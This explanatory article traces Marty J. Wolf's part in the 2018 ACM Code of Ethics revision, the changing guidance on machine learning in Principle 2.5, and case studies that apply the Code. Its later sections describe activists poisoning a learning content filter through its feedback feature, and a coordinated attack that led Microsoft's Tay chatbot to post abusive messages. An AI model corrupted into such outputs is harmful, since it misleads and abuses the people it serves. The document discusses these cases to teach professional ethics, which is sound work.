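# Marty J. Wolf and the 2018 Revision of the ACM Code of Ethics

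## Wolf's part in writing the new code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is an international society for people who work in computing. It was founded in 1947, has its headquarters in New York, and had nearly 100,000 members in 190 countries in 2018. When members renew, they agree to follow its Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct ("the Code"), which sets out what computing professionals owe to the public, their employers and one another. The ACM Council, which governs the society, adopted the current version on 22 June 2018, replacing the one from 1992.

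Marty J. Wolf, a computer scientist at Bemidji State University in Minnesota, sat on the seven-member executive committee that led the writing of the new Code. In 2018 Wolf also co-chaired ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics (COPE), which organised the revision and maintains the Code. The six other members of the executive committee and a wider group of 18 or 19 people also worked on the text, and thousands of ACM members commented on it, so Wolf's own contribution takes some work to identify.

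### What the Code contains

The code fills ten pages in the booklet that ACM (2018) printed. It has 25 principles, each a numbered one-sentence duty followed by a few sentences or paragraphs of guidance on what the duty means in practice.

Section 1 has seven general principles, such as avoiding harm (1.2), being honest (1.3) and respecting privacy (1.6). Section 2 has nine principles on professional work, including the duties to evaluate computer systems and their risks thoroughly (2.5) and to work only where one is competent (2.6). Section 3 has seven principles for leaders. The drafters used "leader" broadly, to cover anyone in a group who has influence, teaching duties or managerial duties. Section 4 has two principles on compliance. The drafters intended the Code for anyone who uses computing in a way that affects others, including students and people who don't belong to ACM.

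Duties like these can conflict. An employer's rule may forbid an engineer to disclose a flaw, and under 2.3 professionals should respect such rules. But staying silent may let people come to harm, which 1.2 is meant to prevent. The drafters wrote in the preamble that the Code is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", and that a professional has to think through which principles apply, "understanding that the public good is the paramount consideration". Ethicists call this a paramountcy clause, a provision that determines which duty prevails when duties conflict. Principle 3.1 restates the idea as a separate duty.

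### The 1992 code and why ACM reopened it

The older code had no such clause. ACM (1992) set out 24 "imperatives", phrased as promises that began "As an ACM member I will". The preamble included a warning that any principle might conflict with another, but the only remedy it offered was "thoughtful consideration of fundamental principles". A thirteen-person task force chaired by Ronald E. Anderson wrote the code. One member, Donald Gotterbarn, later chaired the group that wrote its replacement.

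*Making a Positive Impact* (Brinkman, Gotterbarn and colleagues, 2016), an article in ACM's magazine *Communications of the ACM*, gave the society's reasons for replacing the 1992 code. In 1992 computers mostly stayed in one place, printed bills and kept financial records. By 2016 they were inside pacemakers and insulin pumps, and they helped decide whom to audit and who would get a heart transplant. COPE also often received questions about how to apply the old code, and in the few years before the article many of them had been about artificial intelligence, machine learning and robotics. The article gives no count of these questions, so it is hard to know how much they influenced the decision. The ACM Council then charged COPE with preparing an update, under the name Code 2018.

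Before the new Code came out, Facebook had appeared before Congress over Cambridge Analytica and Google employees had quit over a military drone project, but the revision began before either event. It was under way by September 2016, when ACM (2016) asked members for help with "a simple update of The Code, not a wholesale revision". It asked them to describe how technology and society had changed since 1992, and a task force would do the drafting. Gotterbarn told the reporter for Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* that the aim had been to keep up with technical change in areas such as cybersecurity and AI, rather than to answer particular incidents.

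### The Task Force and its three drafts

That group, the Code 2018 Task Force, had an executive committee of seven: Gotterbarn (chair), Bo Brinkman, Catherine Flick, Michael S. Kirkpatrick, Keith Miller, Kate Vazansky and Wolf. The booklet also lists all seven as members of COPE, so largely the same people organised the revision and led the writing. It lists 19 further task force members on the inside cover but 18 at the end of the Code, where Julia Stoyanovich is missing and Vazansky's name is misprinted.

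The plan was to publish a draft, collect comments, revise it, and repeat the process before sending a final text to the Council. Draft 1 appeared in December 2016, Draft 2 in April 2017 and Draft 3 at the end of that year. People could comment on a discussion website or by email. The Task Force also held focus groups and workshops at two conferences, ETHICOMP (computing ethics) and SIGCSE (computer science education). For Draft 3, it also surveyed members online about each principle. Comments closed on 10 February 2018, and the Council adopted the Code four months later.

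The paramountcy clause first appeared in Draft 1, and its wording changed in later drafts. In Draft 1 it was principle 3.4, that leaders should ensure the public good is "a central concern" in computing work. In the 1992 Code, 3.4 had been a narrower duty to get users' needs stated while a system is being designed. The explanation in *Making a Positive Impact* was stronger than the principle, stating that the obligation to the public "should be the final arbiter in all professional decisions". By Draft 3 the clause had moved up to 3.1 and the public good had become "the central concern". The preamble had also changed. In ACM's side-by-side comparison (2017), the Draft 2 preamble opens with a neutral sentence about "key elements of ethical conduct", while the Draft 3 preamble opens with the claim that computing professionals "must always support the public good".

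That "must" was deliberate. In *ACM Code of Ethics*, the article that accompanied Draft 3, Gotterbarn, Bruckman and colleagues (2018) counted three uses of "must" against 76 of "should", though they missed a fourth "must" in the guidance on retiring old systems. They reasoned that principles sometimes conflict, and a professional who must follow two but can follow only one violates the Code even when the choice is ethically justified. With "should", the professional can set one principle aside and explain why. They kept "must" for the public good because they wanted that consideration alone to carry extra weight. The Task Force dropped this "must" too in the adopted preamble, which keeps the public good as the tie-breaker but in milder language. Professionals now "should" reflect on the wider impact of their work, "consistently supporting the public good".

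Some commenters made a more basic complaint, that "the public good" is too vague to mean anything because there are many different societies. The Task Force conceded that the term was broad and considered naming particular societies, trying to list them all, or leaving society out altogether. It kept the broad term for practical reasons and claimed that there is "a notion of 'good' that resonates with people", which is closer to an assertion than an argument. A professional therefore knows which consideration should take priority but still has to work out what it requires in each case.

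The comments changed the text on other points. Draft 1 had changed the old duty "not to discriminate" to "not to discriminate unfairly", but the Task Force later restored the 1992 wording. It also added principles on security (2.9) and on retiring old systems carefully (3.6). People in military and police work objected that a duty to avoid harm seemed to condemn systems built partly to cause it. In *Programmers need ethics when designing the technologies that influence people's lives*, published in The Conversation, Cherri Pancake, then ACM's president, recalled one of them, a government weapons designer who asked whether the job itself broke the Code. Pancake wrote that the Task Force changed the wording so that systems must be "consistent with the public good". In the adopted Code, that phrase appears in the guidance on unauthorised access to computers (2.8). Principle 1.2 better addresses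 the designer's question, because it requires people who build in harm on purpose to ensure that it is "ethically justified".

The Task Force also turned down requests to shorten the Code to fit on a business card and to include the "right to be forgotten", a term it thought too closely tied to European law. It did add a duty to let people have their data removed. Some commenters wanted explicit language on learning systems, and the Task Force changed its response to them between the drafts and the final text.

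### A letter against the changes

Simonelis, an ACM member, urged others to reject the changes as "generally misguided" in a letter to *Communications* titled *Keep the ACM Code of Ethics As It Is*. The main objection was that computing professionals weren't qualified to do what the draft required. They would have to counter harassment without being police officers, enforce privacy without being lawyers, and secure the public good without being elected officials. Simonelis also read the draft as requiring them to enforce hiring quotas and create "safe spaces", and thought it did nothing significant about security and hacking, which the letter described as "probably the greatest ethical hole in computing today".

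Flick and Miller replied to the letter without Wolf. They said that lawyers and politicians do not always understand complex technical systems and that computing professionals can help them understand. They added that many of the letter's claims were based on misreadings of the Code, but they did not go through the claims one by one.

Some of Simonelis's objections do fail. Draft 3 contained no quotas; the closest it came was a line that professionals "should strive to build diverse teams". It did contain a new principle on secure design. Two of the duties Simonelis objected to, protecting privacy and encouraging acceptance of social responsibilities, were already in the 1992 code that the letter was meant to defend. The complaint that nobody had defined "social responsibilities" is fair, but it applies equally to the 1992 code.

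Simonelis had read Draft 3 correctly on "safe spaces". Under its principle 1.4, professionals were to "create safe, inclusive spaces for all people". The adopted Code drops both that phrase and the one about diverse teams, and says instead that professionals should "foster fair participation of all people". The guidance on security also grew considerably and now covers patching, vulnerability reporting and telling people about data breaches. There is little reason to credit the letter with either change. *Communications* published it on 21 February 2018, eleven days after comments had closed, and other commenters had already argued both for and against the language on harassment in the same principle. Simonelis promised to vote against the new Code if the membership ever voted on it, but the Council adopted it.

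### What belongs to Wolf

Wolf's offices are the easy part. The booklet has Wolf on the executive committee and, with Gotterbarn, as co-chair of COPE.

Three articles in *Communications* introduced the three drafts to members, and only Gotterbarn, Miller and Wolf co-wrote all of them. Brinkman was the fourth author of the first article. The second, *Listening to Professional Voices* (2017), had six authors, including Brinkman, Flick and Wolf. Wolf wrote the third with Gotterbarn, Amy Bruckman, Flick and Miller. He also co-wrote *Dynamic Technology Challenges Static Codes of Ethics* (2017), a paper on the revision process, with five others.

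Wolf's name comes last on all four papers, but this doesn't indicate how much he contributed, since the lists are alphabetical except that Gotterbarn comes first on the third article. *The Continual Evolution of Interest in Computing Ethics* (Gotterbarn, Wolf and colleagues, 2018), a short piece from June 2018, lists Wolf second, ahead of Flick and Miller. That may reflect a larger share of the work on that piece, but it is weak evidence about his part in writing the Code.

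The text closest to Wolf's own words is the introduction to the Code booklet, which he and Gotterbarn signed as co-chairs and which advises readers on how to use the Code. They describe a book-reading app that lets people with poor eyesight enlarge the type. The app meets its specification, but the instructions for enlarging the type are in tiny print. Wolf and Gotterbarn call this "an ethical failure", because the developers attended to the technical requirement and forgot the person who would use it. They also warn against picking out a single principle and stopping there, and suggest that readers think of a recent project before they start on the Code, then ask how that project could have done more good.

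There are more specific records of what others on the committee did. In *ACM Committee on Professional Ethics (COPE)*, a page on a personal university website, Kirkpatrick claims to have rewritten the guidance under the principles, using feedback from thousands of ACM members. This is Kirkpatrick's own account, and others may have contributed to the rewriting, but it is the most specific claim any of the seven has made about the wording. Kirkpatrick also wrote case studies to accompany the Code. *ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals* records that Flick and Kirkpatrick explained the Code on Reddit when it came out. ACM (2018) quoted Gotterbarn in its announcement.

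The booklet, the articles on the drafts, and Wolf's interview for InformationWeek's *ACM Updates Code of Ethics for Computer Pros* (2018) do not credit Wolf with any particular sentence of the Code. The record indicates that Wolf shared in the committee's work from the first draft to the printed booklet and regularly helped explain the Code to members. Wolf continued to explain it afterwards, running a session for computer science teachers with Gotterbarn and Kirkpatrick.

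Wolf told InformationWeek that one aim of the revision was to give members something to take to an employer when a project troubled them, as the drone work had troubled people at Google. Another aim concerned systems that drift from their intended purpose. Wolf said professionals need to monitor how people use a system and any change in that use. The Code includes such duties in 2.5, on risk, and 3.7, on systems that become part of society's infrastructure, but Wolf did not claim to have written either.

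## How the code came to name machine learning

The words "machine learning" occur once in the Code, in the guidance under Principle 2.5, the duty to evaluate computer systems and their risks thoroughly. Professionals should take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce the risks of machine learning systems, meaning software whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The phrase was added late and is in none of the three drafts that the Task Force published for comment. The drafters, including Wolf, had twice explained why they would not name such technologies.

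### Principle 2.5 from draft to draft

The one-sentence principle stayed the same from Draft 1 to the adopted Code. All the movement was in the guidance beneath it.

Draft 1, which the Task Force published in *Making a Positive Impact*, contained nothing about systems that learn. It required members to evaluate systems objectively, declare conflicts of interest and report signs of danger. Draft 2 added the two sentences that matter most for AI, one on "self-changing systems" and one on systems whose risks nobody can foresee.

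| Version | Learning systems | Systems with unpredictable risks | Reporting danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1, December 2016 | Nothing | Nothing | Signs of danger "must be reported" to people who can or should resolve them |
| Draft 2, April 2017 | "Extraordinary care" with "self-changing systems" | Reassess risk frequently "as the system develops", or do not deploy | Signs of danger "should be reported" to the same people |
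| Draft 3, end of 2017 | Same as Draft 2 | Reassess risk frequently "as the system evolves in use", or do not deploy | Issues that might result in major risk "should be reported"; no recipient given |
| Adopted Code, June 2018 | "Extraordinary care" with "machine learning systems" | Same as Draft 3 | Such issues "must be reported to appropriate parties" |

Small wording changes in Draft 3 widened the deployment sentence. In Draft 2 it covered systems whose future risks "are unpredictable", and in Draft 3 it covered systems whose risks "cannot be reliably predicted". A team with a rough forecast could deny that its system was unpredictable, but would find it harder to call the forecast reliable. Draft 2's "as the system develops" could also have meant the months before release, while Draft 3's "as the system evolves in use" can only mean after release. Footnotes in ACM's side-by-side comparison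 of the two drafts explain many of the changes, but not these.

Replacing "self-changing" with "machine learning" changed which systems the guidance covers. Suppose a bank trains a model on past loans, then uses it unchanged for two years. That is machine learning, but the Draft 3 wording might have missed it because the model never changes itself. A program that rewrites its own rules without learning from data fits the Draft 3 term but not the adopted one. Frozen models are far more common than such programs, so the change probably brought in more systems than it excluded. People do confuse the two ideas. The reporter for Xconomy described machine learning systems as ones that "modify their own actions as they carry out tasks", which is closer to the Draft 3 term than to the adopted one.

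### The policy against naming technologies

ACM's reluctance to name technologies goes back to the 1992 code. According to *Making a Positive Impact*, ACM replaced rules about specific technologies with broad principles in that revision because the old rules might become outdated.

By the time Brinkman and colleagues presented Draft 2 in April 2017, commenters had asked for explicit principles on artificial intelligence and on cyber security. The Task Force turned down both requests, arguing that guidance on particular technologies was beyond the scope of a code for such a broad group. It also thought the duties already followed from the general principles. For example, it derived from Principle 2.5 a duty for people working in AI to analyse in advance the possible effects of "self-mutating code". The Task Force also expected supporting material to be much easier to update than the Code,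 which would let ACM react faster to new applications.

Commenters on Draft 2 complained again, this time that the Code did not address systems that learn or algorithmic transparency (roughly, whether people can see how a program reaches its results). The drafters wrote in *ACM Code of Ethics* that they agreed, but they again declined to name either one. They wanted language that would apply to new technologies as they emerged, so they tried to cover both "implicitly". They pointed to new wording on transparency in 1.3 and to the guidance in 2.5 on releasing what they now called "self-modifying systems".

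A good argument for this policy is that if the 1992 drafters had singled out expert systems, the rule-based AI of their day, the passage would have been little help to anyone by 2016. But the Task Force was already departing from the policy as it defended it, since "self-changing systems" is also a class of technology, only with a vaguer name. In Draft 3, the Task Force reversed half of its earlier refusal by giving cyber security its own principle, 2.9.

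The adopted Code then named machine learning, and the Task Force does not seem to have published a reason. Its last explanatory article accompanied Draft 3, before the change, and there appears to be no annotated comparison of Draft 3 with the final text. In its announcement, ACM gave general reasons for the whole revision, such as advances in computing technology. Gotterbarn's remark to Xconomy about keeping up with AI was just as general. In their slides for an ACM talk, *Leveraging the ACM Code Of Ethics against ethical snake oil*, Gotterbarn and Wolf (2020) recalled that the Task Force had "described what changed and why for each draft". That is broadly right about the three drafts, but members got no such account of the adopted Code, which was a fourth version.

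The most likely explanation is that commenters kept asking. They had raised AI in both earlier rounds, and the survey on Draft 3 gave them another chance. The drafters may also have decided that few readers would know what "self-changing" meant. Both explanations are guesses, and there is no record of who proposed the new words, so nobody can credit them to Wolf. He does share credit for the policy they depart from, because he co-wrote the articles that set it out.

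After 2018, ACM mostly returned to addressing AI in separate documents. ACM (2022) issued a statement on responsible algorithmic systems that gave its own definition of AI as systems that use machine learning or other approaches from that field. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, ACM's US policy committee proposed a separate set of principles, on algorithmic decision-making, which ACM described as "consistent with the ACM Code of Ethics".

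Wolf and Gotterbarn have also argued from general principles. In their 2020 slides, they made fun of the growing number of AI ethics codes, each seemingly written in the belief that no one had thought of the idea before. In *Closing the AI Responsibility Gap with the Code of Ethics*, Gotterbarn and Wolf (2024) responded to the claim that sometimes no human can be morally responsible for what a machine does. They argued that this debate treats responsibility mainly as blame after the event. Developers also have what the philosopher John Ladd called positive responsibility, a duty to think ahead about what ought to be done. In their extended abstract, they support this by quoting guidance from Principle 2.2, on competence and awareness of social context. They do not mention Principle 2.5, although its duty to keep reassessing a system's risks is a good example of what Ladd meant.

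### What "must" and "should" imply for 2.5

The other late change to 2.5 made reporting major risks a "must". In Draft 3, Gotterbarn and colleagues used "should" for duties that can yield to another principle and "must" for duties that cannot. Draft 3 had no "must" in 2.5, so every "should" in its guidance could yield, including the one on reporting major risks.

ACM's printed version of the adopted Code has five "musts". Two are in 2.3, on obeying rules and on accepting the consequences of breaking them. The other three are new since Draft 3. Professionals must report issues that might result in major risk (2.5), admit when they lack the expertise for a job (2.6), and take extraordinary precautions if they break into a malicious system to disrupt it (2.8). The drafters did not publish a new explanation of "must". If their earlier explanation still applies, the duty to report is now stronger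 than nearly everything else in the Code.

Suppose an engineer finds a serious fault in a diagnostic model, and the employer treats the test results as confidential. Under 1.7 the engineer "should" protect confidential information, but under 2.5 the engineer "must" report the fault, so the duty to report takes precedence. How much difference this makes depends on who the "appropriate parties" to receive the report are, which the Code does not define. If they are the engineer's own managers, reporting the fault breaches no confidence. Principle 1.2 covers reporting outside the company, in weaker terms. If leaders do not act, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, after a careful assessment of the situation.

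The "must" was also a return to older wording. Draft 1 had many "musts", including one on reporting danger, and the Task Force removed most of them in Draft 2 when it replaced "imperatives" with "principles". Gotterbarn and Wolf noted in their slides that members who marked "disagree" sometimes wanted a position stated more strongly. This may help explain why the "must" came back, but the slides do not connect that feedback with 2.5.

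The rest of 2.5 is weaker. It says that computing professionals "should" take extraordinary care with machine learning, and the whole list of principles in section 2 follows the words "A computing professional should". But some of the strongest language in the Code uses neither "must" nor "should". A system with unpredictable risks "requires" reassessment, and under 1.2 people who build in harm on purpose are "obligated" to justify it. The drafters' account of "must" and "should" did not cover "requires" or "obligated". ACM's own booklet also blurs the distinction. In one of its case studies, about a medical researcher who links three data sets, the analysis cites 2.5 as saying that the team "must consider possible future risks", where the Code uses "should".

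### The sentence on deployment

The most demanding part of 2.5 for an AI developer is the sentence on deployment. If a system's future risks "cannot be reliably predicted", the people responsible must either reassess the risk frequently as the system evolves in use or not deploy it.

The condition also applies to systems that don't use machine learning. The researcher's tool in the case study only matches records, yet the analysis applies 2.5 to it because other people might later combine the merged data with further sources and identify the patients. Read literally, the condition could cover almost any large system. The drafters wrote in the guidance to 3.5 of "the improbability of anticipating every possible operating condition" and "the inevitability of software errors". The condition's scope therefore depends heavily on what counts as reliable prediction, and they did not specify which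 risks a developer has to predict, how far ahead, or how accurately. The maker of a diagnostic model could cite its error rate on test data as a reliable prediction, and a critic could answer that the test data came from last year's patients at a different hospital.

A system with unpredictable risks can therefore be released, provided that somebody keeps reassessing them. But there is no rule for what to do if the risks grow. A company could reassess its system every month, find more risk each time, leave it running, and still comply with the letter of the sentence. The case for switching the system off has to rest on other parts of the Code, mainly the duty in 1.2 to undo or mitigate unintended harm.

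The code doesn't specify how often "frequent" is either. Reassessment is supposed to follow the system as it evolves, so a model retrained every night presumably needs more checks than one replaced once a year. A frozen model also needs some, because its users and the data they feed it will change.

It is also unclear who decides whether to deploy a system. The Code is for individual professionals, but companies usually make that decision. An engineer can give an honest evaluation, report the risk and, under 2.6, use personal ethical judgment as the "final guide" on whether to work on the project. Leaders can do more, since 3.4 makes them responsible for policies consistent with the Code. But if they decide to go ahead, the system will ship even if an engineer has done everything 2.5 requires.

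Some of this vagueness was deliberate. Commenters had asked for precise definitions of terms such as "harm", but the Task Force refused because social values shift and professionals should exercise their own judgment. Gotterbarn told Xconomy that the Code was not a comprehensive list of obligations, since new circumstances would bring unprecedented challenges. This is a reasonable defence of leaving "harm" open, but a weaker one for "frequent" and "reliably", which engineers could define for a given type of system in the kind of supporting material the Task Force preferred.

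### Other principles that bear on AI

The Code has no principle on autonomous systems. It does not use the terms "artificial intelligence", "autonomous" or "robot", although the Task Force acknowledged early on that commenters were worried about autonomous machines making ethically significant decisions. Someone who builds a self-driving car or an automated weapon has to rely on Principle 2.5 and several general duties.

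Under 1.1, professionals acknowledge that "all people are stakeholders in computing", which includes people who never use the system, such as a loan applicant scored by a bank's model. Draft 1 had "computing and its artifacts" instead of "computing". When the Task Force presented Draft 2, it explained that "and its artifacts" covered things that emerge from code as well as the code itself, and that it had in mind algorithms that come out of machine learning rather than directly from a designer. But the text of Draft 2 printed with that explanation no longer contained the phrase. The adopted guidance keeps Draft 2's rule that the less advantaged should get more attention and priority when the interests of groups conflict, which could matter for automated decisions.

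Under Principle 1.2, on avoiding harm, professionals should carefully analyse the consequences of the "emergent properties of systems", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that arises from the way parts interact. In Draft 3, the Task Force added a duty to justify intended harm. According to a footnote in ACM's comparison, it did so to make clear that the Code does not prohibit work in the defence industry. Draft 3 required professionals to minimise only unintended harm, and the adopted text extends this duty to all harm. The same duties apply to autonomous weapons as to any other weapon, and the Code does not separately require a person to approve each use of force.

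The drafters expected Principle 1.3, on honesty, to deal with systems that are "opaque even to their developers", but they changed it only slightly for this purpose. Drafts 1 and 2 already required professionals to disclose a system's limitations and potential problems in full. Draft 3 mainly added that professionals should "be transparent", and the adopted Code added the system's capabilities to what they should disclose. The duty doesn't fully solve the problem, because developers can't disclose a limitation they don't know about. They can still tell people that they don't understand how the system reaches its results, so the duty is most useful if opacity itself counts as a limitation.

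Principle 1.4, on fairness, gained two relevant sentences after Draft 3. Under the first, "even careful decision processes" should offer some way to seek redress. A person denied a loan by a model should therefore be able to challenge the decision, though the guidance doesn't guarantee an explanation or a human reviewer. Under the second, professionals should avoid creating systems that "disenfranchise or oppress people". Pancake connected the second with AI in an essay that Scientific American also ran, as *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code*. Her examples were loan-default predictions biased against people in particular areas and facial recognition software that had matched members of Congress to criminals' mug shots.

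Principle 2.9, on security, ends with another late addition, which states that where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". This is oddly mild compared with 2.5, under which even a developer who cannot predict the risks should either keep reassessing them or not deploy. Because the sentence is in a principle on security, it is also debatable whether it applies to other kinds of harm, such as biased decisions, though the firmer duties in 1.2 do.

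Principle 3.7 concerns systems that become part of society's infrastructure, in areas such as government, healthcare and education. It dates from Draft 1. When the Task Force presented Draft 2, it described the principle as calling for deeper analysis of "emergent systems such as machine learning", but the principle has never contained those words. It applies to any technology that people have come to depend on widely. Leaders should set policies for fair access, and professionals should monitor how society uses the system, because their responsibilities are likely to change as more people adopt it. The drafters strengthened one part that matters for new technology. In Drafts 1 and 2, there "may be a duty" to develop a standard of care where no appropriate one existed, but from Draft 3 onwards professionals "have a duty" to ensure that somebody does.

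## Applying the code to a content filter and a chatbot

COPE published a method called CARE and five fictional cases in the Code booklet to help professionals use the judgment that the Code leaves to them. One case is about a machine learning web filter that its users corrupt. While the Code was still in draft, Wolf and his co-authors published a paper on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, a real system that went wrong in a similar way.

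### CARE and Proactive CARE

CARE stands for Consider, Analyze, Review and Evaluate. Kirkpatrick, COPE's education coordinator, signed the page that introduces it in ACM's booklet. Each step consists of questions, mostly in the past tense because readers use them to judge what somebody has already done. In their 2020 talk, Gotterbarn and Wolf presented "Proactive CARE", a version for people who haven't yet decided what to build. COPE expanded the questions in a 2021 ACM handout, *Proactive CARE for Computing Professionals*, which acknowledges Wolf and four others.

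| Step | CARE, 2018 | Proactive CARE, 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider | Who acted, who was affected and how, and what else would it help to know? | Whose job, circumstances or experiences might change? Whose expertise does the project need? What are the alternatives? |
| Analyze | Which rights were affected? Which technical facts, principles and values mattered most? | What does the team owe each group of people under each alternative? Which facts and principles bear on it? |
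| Review | What duties, powers and policies shaped the choice? What could have changed the outcome? | Which duties and policies matter most? Is there a more creative option? If so, go back to Consider. |
| Evaluate | Which actions supported or violated the Code, and were they justified? How might the case guide later ones? | Which option is best, and what are its trade-offs? How will the team monitor the results? |

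The 2018 version goes through its stages once, from Consider to Evaluate. In the later version, the team returns to the start if a new idea comes up at the Review stage, and work continues after the decision because somebody has to monitor its effects. This fits the continuing reassessment in Principle 2.5.

Gotterbarn and Wolf applied Proactive CARE to a feature for enlarging type, similar to the one in the reading app from their introduction to the Code. A team that only wants to meet the specification picks a font and writes the function, while one using Proactive CARE also asks who the "non-standard" users are and what would work best for someone with dyslexia, who may need something other than bigger letters.

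Neither version includes a way to weigh one answer against another. In the booklet's first worked case, a security team wants to release a worm that will destroy the servers of Rogue, a web host that shelters spammers and malware. Considering who might be affected identifies honest shops that use the same host. The analysis narrows the relevant principles to 1.2, on harm, and 2.8, on unauthorised access. The review also covers Rogue's refusal of every request to act and the lack of a remedy in local law. COPE accepted the worm, provided that its makers try other approaches first and take precautions to protect the shops' data. Somebody who cared more about the shops could follow the same four steps and reject the worm.

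### ACM's findings on Blocker Plus

The US Children's Internet Protection Act requires public schools and libraries to block material deemed harmful to minors. In COPE's case "Malicious Input to Content Filters", a company makes a filter called Blocker Plus for these institutions, and parents also use it at home. The filter first used a central blacklist, but the company found it difficult to keep up to date, so the developers trained a model to recognise inappropriate pages, using feedback from home and library users. They were pleased with the early results, released the model and kept refining it with more feedback.

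Then people complained that the filter was wrongly blocking pages. It was blocking more and more material on gay and lesbian marriage, vaccination and climate change, none of which the law covers. Activist groups seemed to have used the feedback feature to corrupt the model.

COPE began its summary analysis in the booklet by noting that filtering is a form of censorship, but that children are a protected group and adults can have the filter turned off on request. It therefore found the basic product consistent with 1.1, on contributing to society, and 2.3, on respecting rules.

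The problems came from the filter's learning model, which was complex and risky enough to call for "extraordinary care" under 2.5. Under 2.9, on security, the company should have protected it better against deliberate misuse. The filter was suppressing information of legitimate public interest and discriminating by sexual orientation, which raised concerns under 1.2, on harm, and 1.4, on fairness. Because schools had come to depend on the filter, the developers also had an added duty of stewardship under 3.7 and had to correct the problem.

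A longer version on ACM's website, the *Case Study* on malicious inputs to content filters, continues the story and judges the company more harshly. The leaders decide they cannot easily correct the model. They close the accounts linked to the activists but keep the model running, because an older one would miss known bad pages and, they believe, carry more legal and business risk. ACM found outright violations of 1.2, 1.4, 2.9 and 3.7. It added violations of 1.3, 2.4 and 2.7, because the company had not properly told stakeholders and the public about the system's limitations.

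The finding about disclosure is the easiest to defend. The one about security is weaker, because Principle 2.9 requires "due diligence", and a determined attacker can succeed even against a diligent company. ACM doesn't describe the company's safeguards, so it seems to infer carelessness from the attack's success. The booklet's milder wording, that 2.9 "suggests" better protections, fits the facts more closely.

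ACM also faulted the activists under 2.8, arguing that open access to a system doesn't authorise malicious use. But the company had asked users which pages to block. An activist who sincerely thought a page unsuitable for children was using the feature as offered, and ACM doesn't explain how to tell honest feedback from misuse.

Oddly, neither version uses the sentence in 2.5 that fits Blocker Plus best, the one on deployment.

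### Taking Blocker Plus through the four steps

COPE applied the full CARE process only to the first two cases in the booklet, and Blocker Plus is the fifth. The analysis below applies the 2018 questions to Blocker Plus, but its reasoning and conclusions are not COPE's.

The people to consider include pupils, parents, librarians, the company's staff, the publishers of the blocked pages, and a gay teenager who can look things up only on the school's computers. An adult in a library can ask for the filter to be turned off, but a pupil generally can't. Complaints probably understate the harm, because people who never see a page often don't know what they missed. Before deciding anything, the team would want to know how many pages the filter wrongly blocks, when the wrongful blocking began, and whether the company stored each piece of feedback with the sender's account.

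The false feedback has already shaped the model, so closing the activists' accounts prevents further damage but doesn't repair the model. If the company stored feedback by account, it can remove the suspect feedback and retrain. Otherwise, it may have to go back to data from before the attack.

The company couldn't know who would send feedback or why, so it is hard to argue that it could reliably predict the risks. It therefore had to reassess them frequently under Principle 2.5. The developers discovered the problem by reading complaints, which suggests that customers, rather than the company, were reassessing the risks. The company also had to undo or mitigate the harm under Principle 1.2 and offer some redress under Principle 1.4.

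The team has more options than the two the leaders compared. It could stop the model learning from feedback, unblock the affected pages by hand, and have a person approve any new block on the topics under attack. Meanwhile, it could tell schools and libraries what had happened and retrain the model on cleaned data. This would take staff time, and some bad pages would get through while reviewers caught up.

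This option looks better than what the leaders did. They had one good reason for keeping the model, since a filter that misses known bad pages fails to protect children and may put schools in breach of the law. The public good takes priority under the Code, so business risk is a weaker reason, and neither reason justifies keeping quiet.

But if the manual work proves too slow and the company must choose between a filter that lets through some pornography and one that hides some health information, the Code doesn't determine the answer. Principle 1.1 gives priority to less advantaged people, but either kind of mistake could harm children, so somebody has to decide how many of each to tolerate.

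### Automated weapons

In the Blocker Plus case, a model did something its makers didn't want, but much of the danger in ACM's *Case Study* on automated active response weaponry comes from a system that works as planned. Q Industries, a fictional defence contractor, makes bomb-defusing robots and crowd-monitoring drones. Protesters attack the machines, so the company adds facial recognition to record who is present and detect threats. It then adds automated tear gas, pepper spray and acoustic weapons.

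Several governments secretly ask for lethal versions. When Q's leaders agree, some engineers resign and plan to speak out, and Q sues them for breaking their confidentiality agreements.

ACM found that Q had already failed to take "extraordinary care" with the facial recognition, because it hadn't accounted for the risk that someone would use it to suppress free speech and association. On this reading, Principle 2.5 covers what customers might do with an accurate model as well as the model's errors. ACM also judged the weapons' harm unjustified under Principle 1.2, since they could hurt innocent people without due process. The analysis mostly concerns the facial recognition and the non-lethal weapons, and leaves open whether any automated weapon, such as one that fires only at incoming missiles, could be justified.

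ACM's view of the lawsuit is harder to follow. It found the engineers justified in speaking out under 1.2, 1.7 and 2.7. It also found the lawsuit justified, because under 2.3 people who break rules must accept the consequences. But a duty to accept the consequences of a lawsuit doesn't show that the lawsuit is right. Principle 1.7 is also a poor basis for going public, because it allows professionals to disclose confidential evidence of a violation only "to appropriate authorities". The engineers have a better case under the whistleblowing guidance in 1.2.

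### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, hoping the chatbot would learn how people talk by talking with them. Within 24 hours it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Fortune (2016) reported that one tweet insulted Zoe Quinn, a game developer who had already received a lot of online abuse. Quinn blamed "content-neutral algorithms".

MIT Technology Review wrote that Tay's behaviour "should surprise nobody at Microsoft", and cited the AI expert Azeem Azhar, who thought the company should have built in filters from the start. Peter Lee replied for Microsoft that the company had done a lot of filtering, run user studies and stress-tested Tay, but that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability.

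In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argued that all learning software has this kind of vulnerability. They defined learning software as "any software that changes its program in response to its interactions". Developers test ordinary software against a specification and release a version that does not change on its own. If it fails, they can usually trace the failure to the code and patch it. Learning software keeps changing after release, and its developers may not understand how its neural network produces a given behaviour. The paper therefore assigned "an additional burden of care" to developers whose learning software deals with the public.

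Miller and colleagues cited only one professional code, the 1992 ACM code, although Miller and Wolf were then helping to replace it. They quoted its duty to evaluate systems and their risks thoroughly, which the 2018 Code keeps word for word as Principle 2.5. They argued that Microsoft's developers may not have anticipated this particular attack, but should have anticipated that Tay might do something unexpected.

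A team that can't foresee every risk can still limit the damage from a surprise, for example by starting with a small audience or having someone check messages before they go out.

Miller and colleagues then set out four requirements for software that learns from the public:

- Developers should control the environment in which the software first learns, so that it picks up good behaviour and isolates bad behaviour. Microsoft should have used volunteers and regulated what they could tell Tay.
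- Governments should protect the public with better law and regulation, and something like the review boards that oversee university research on people should examine all such software.
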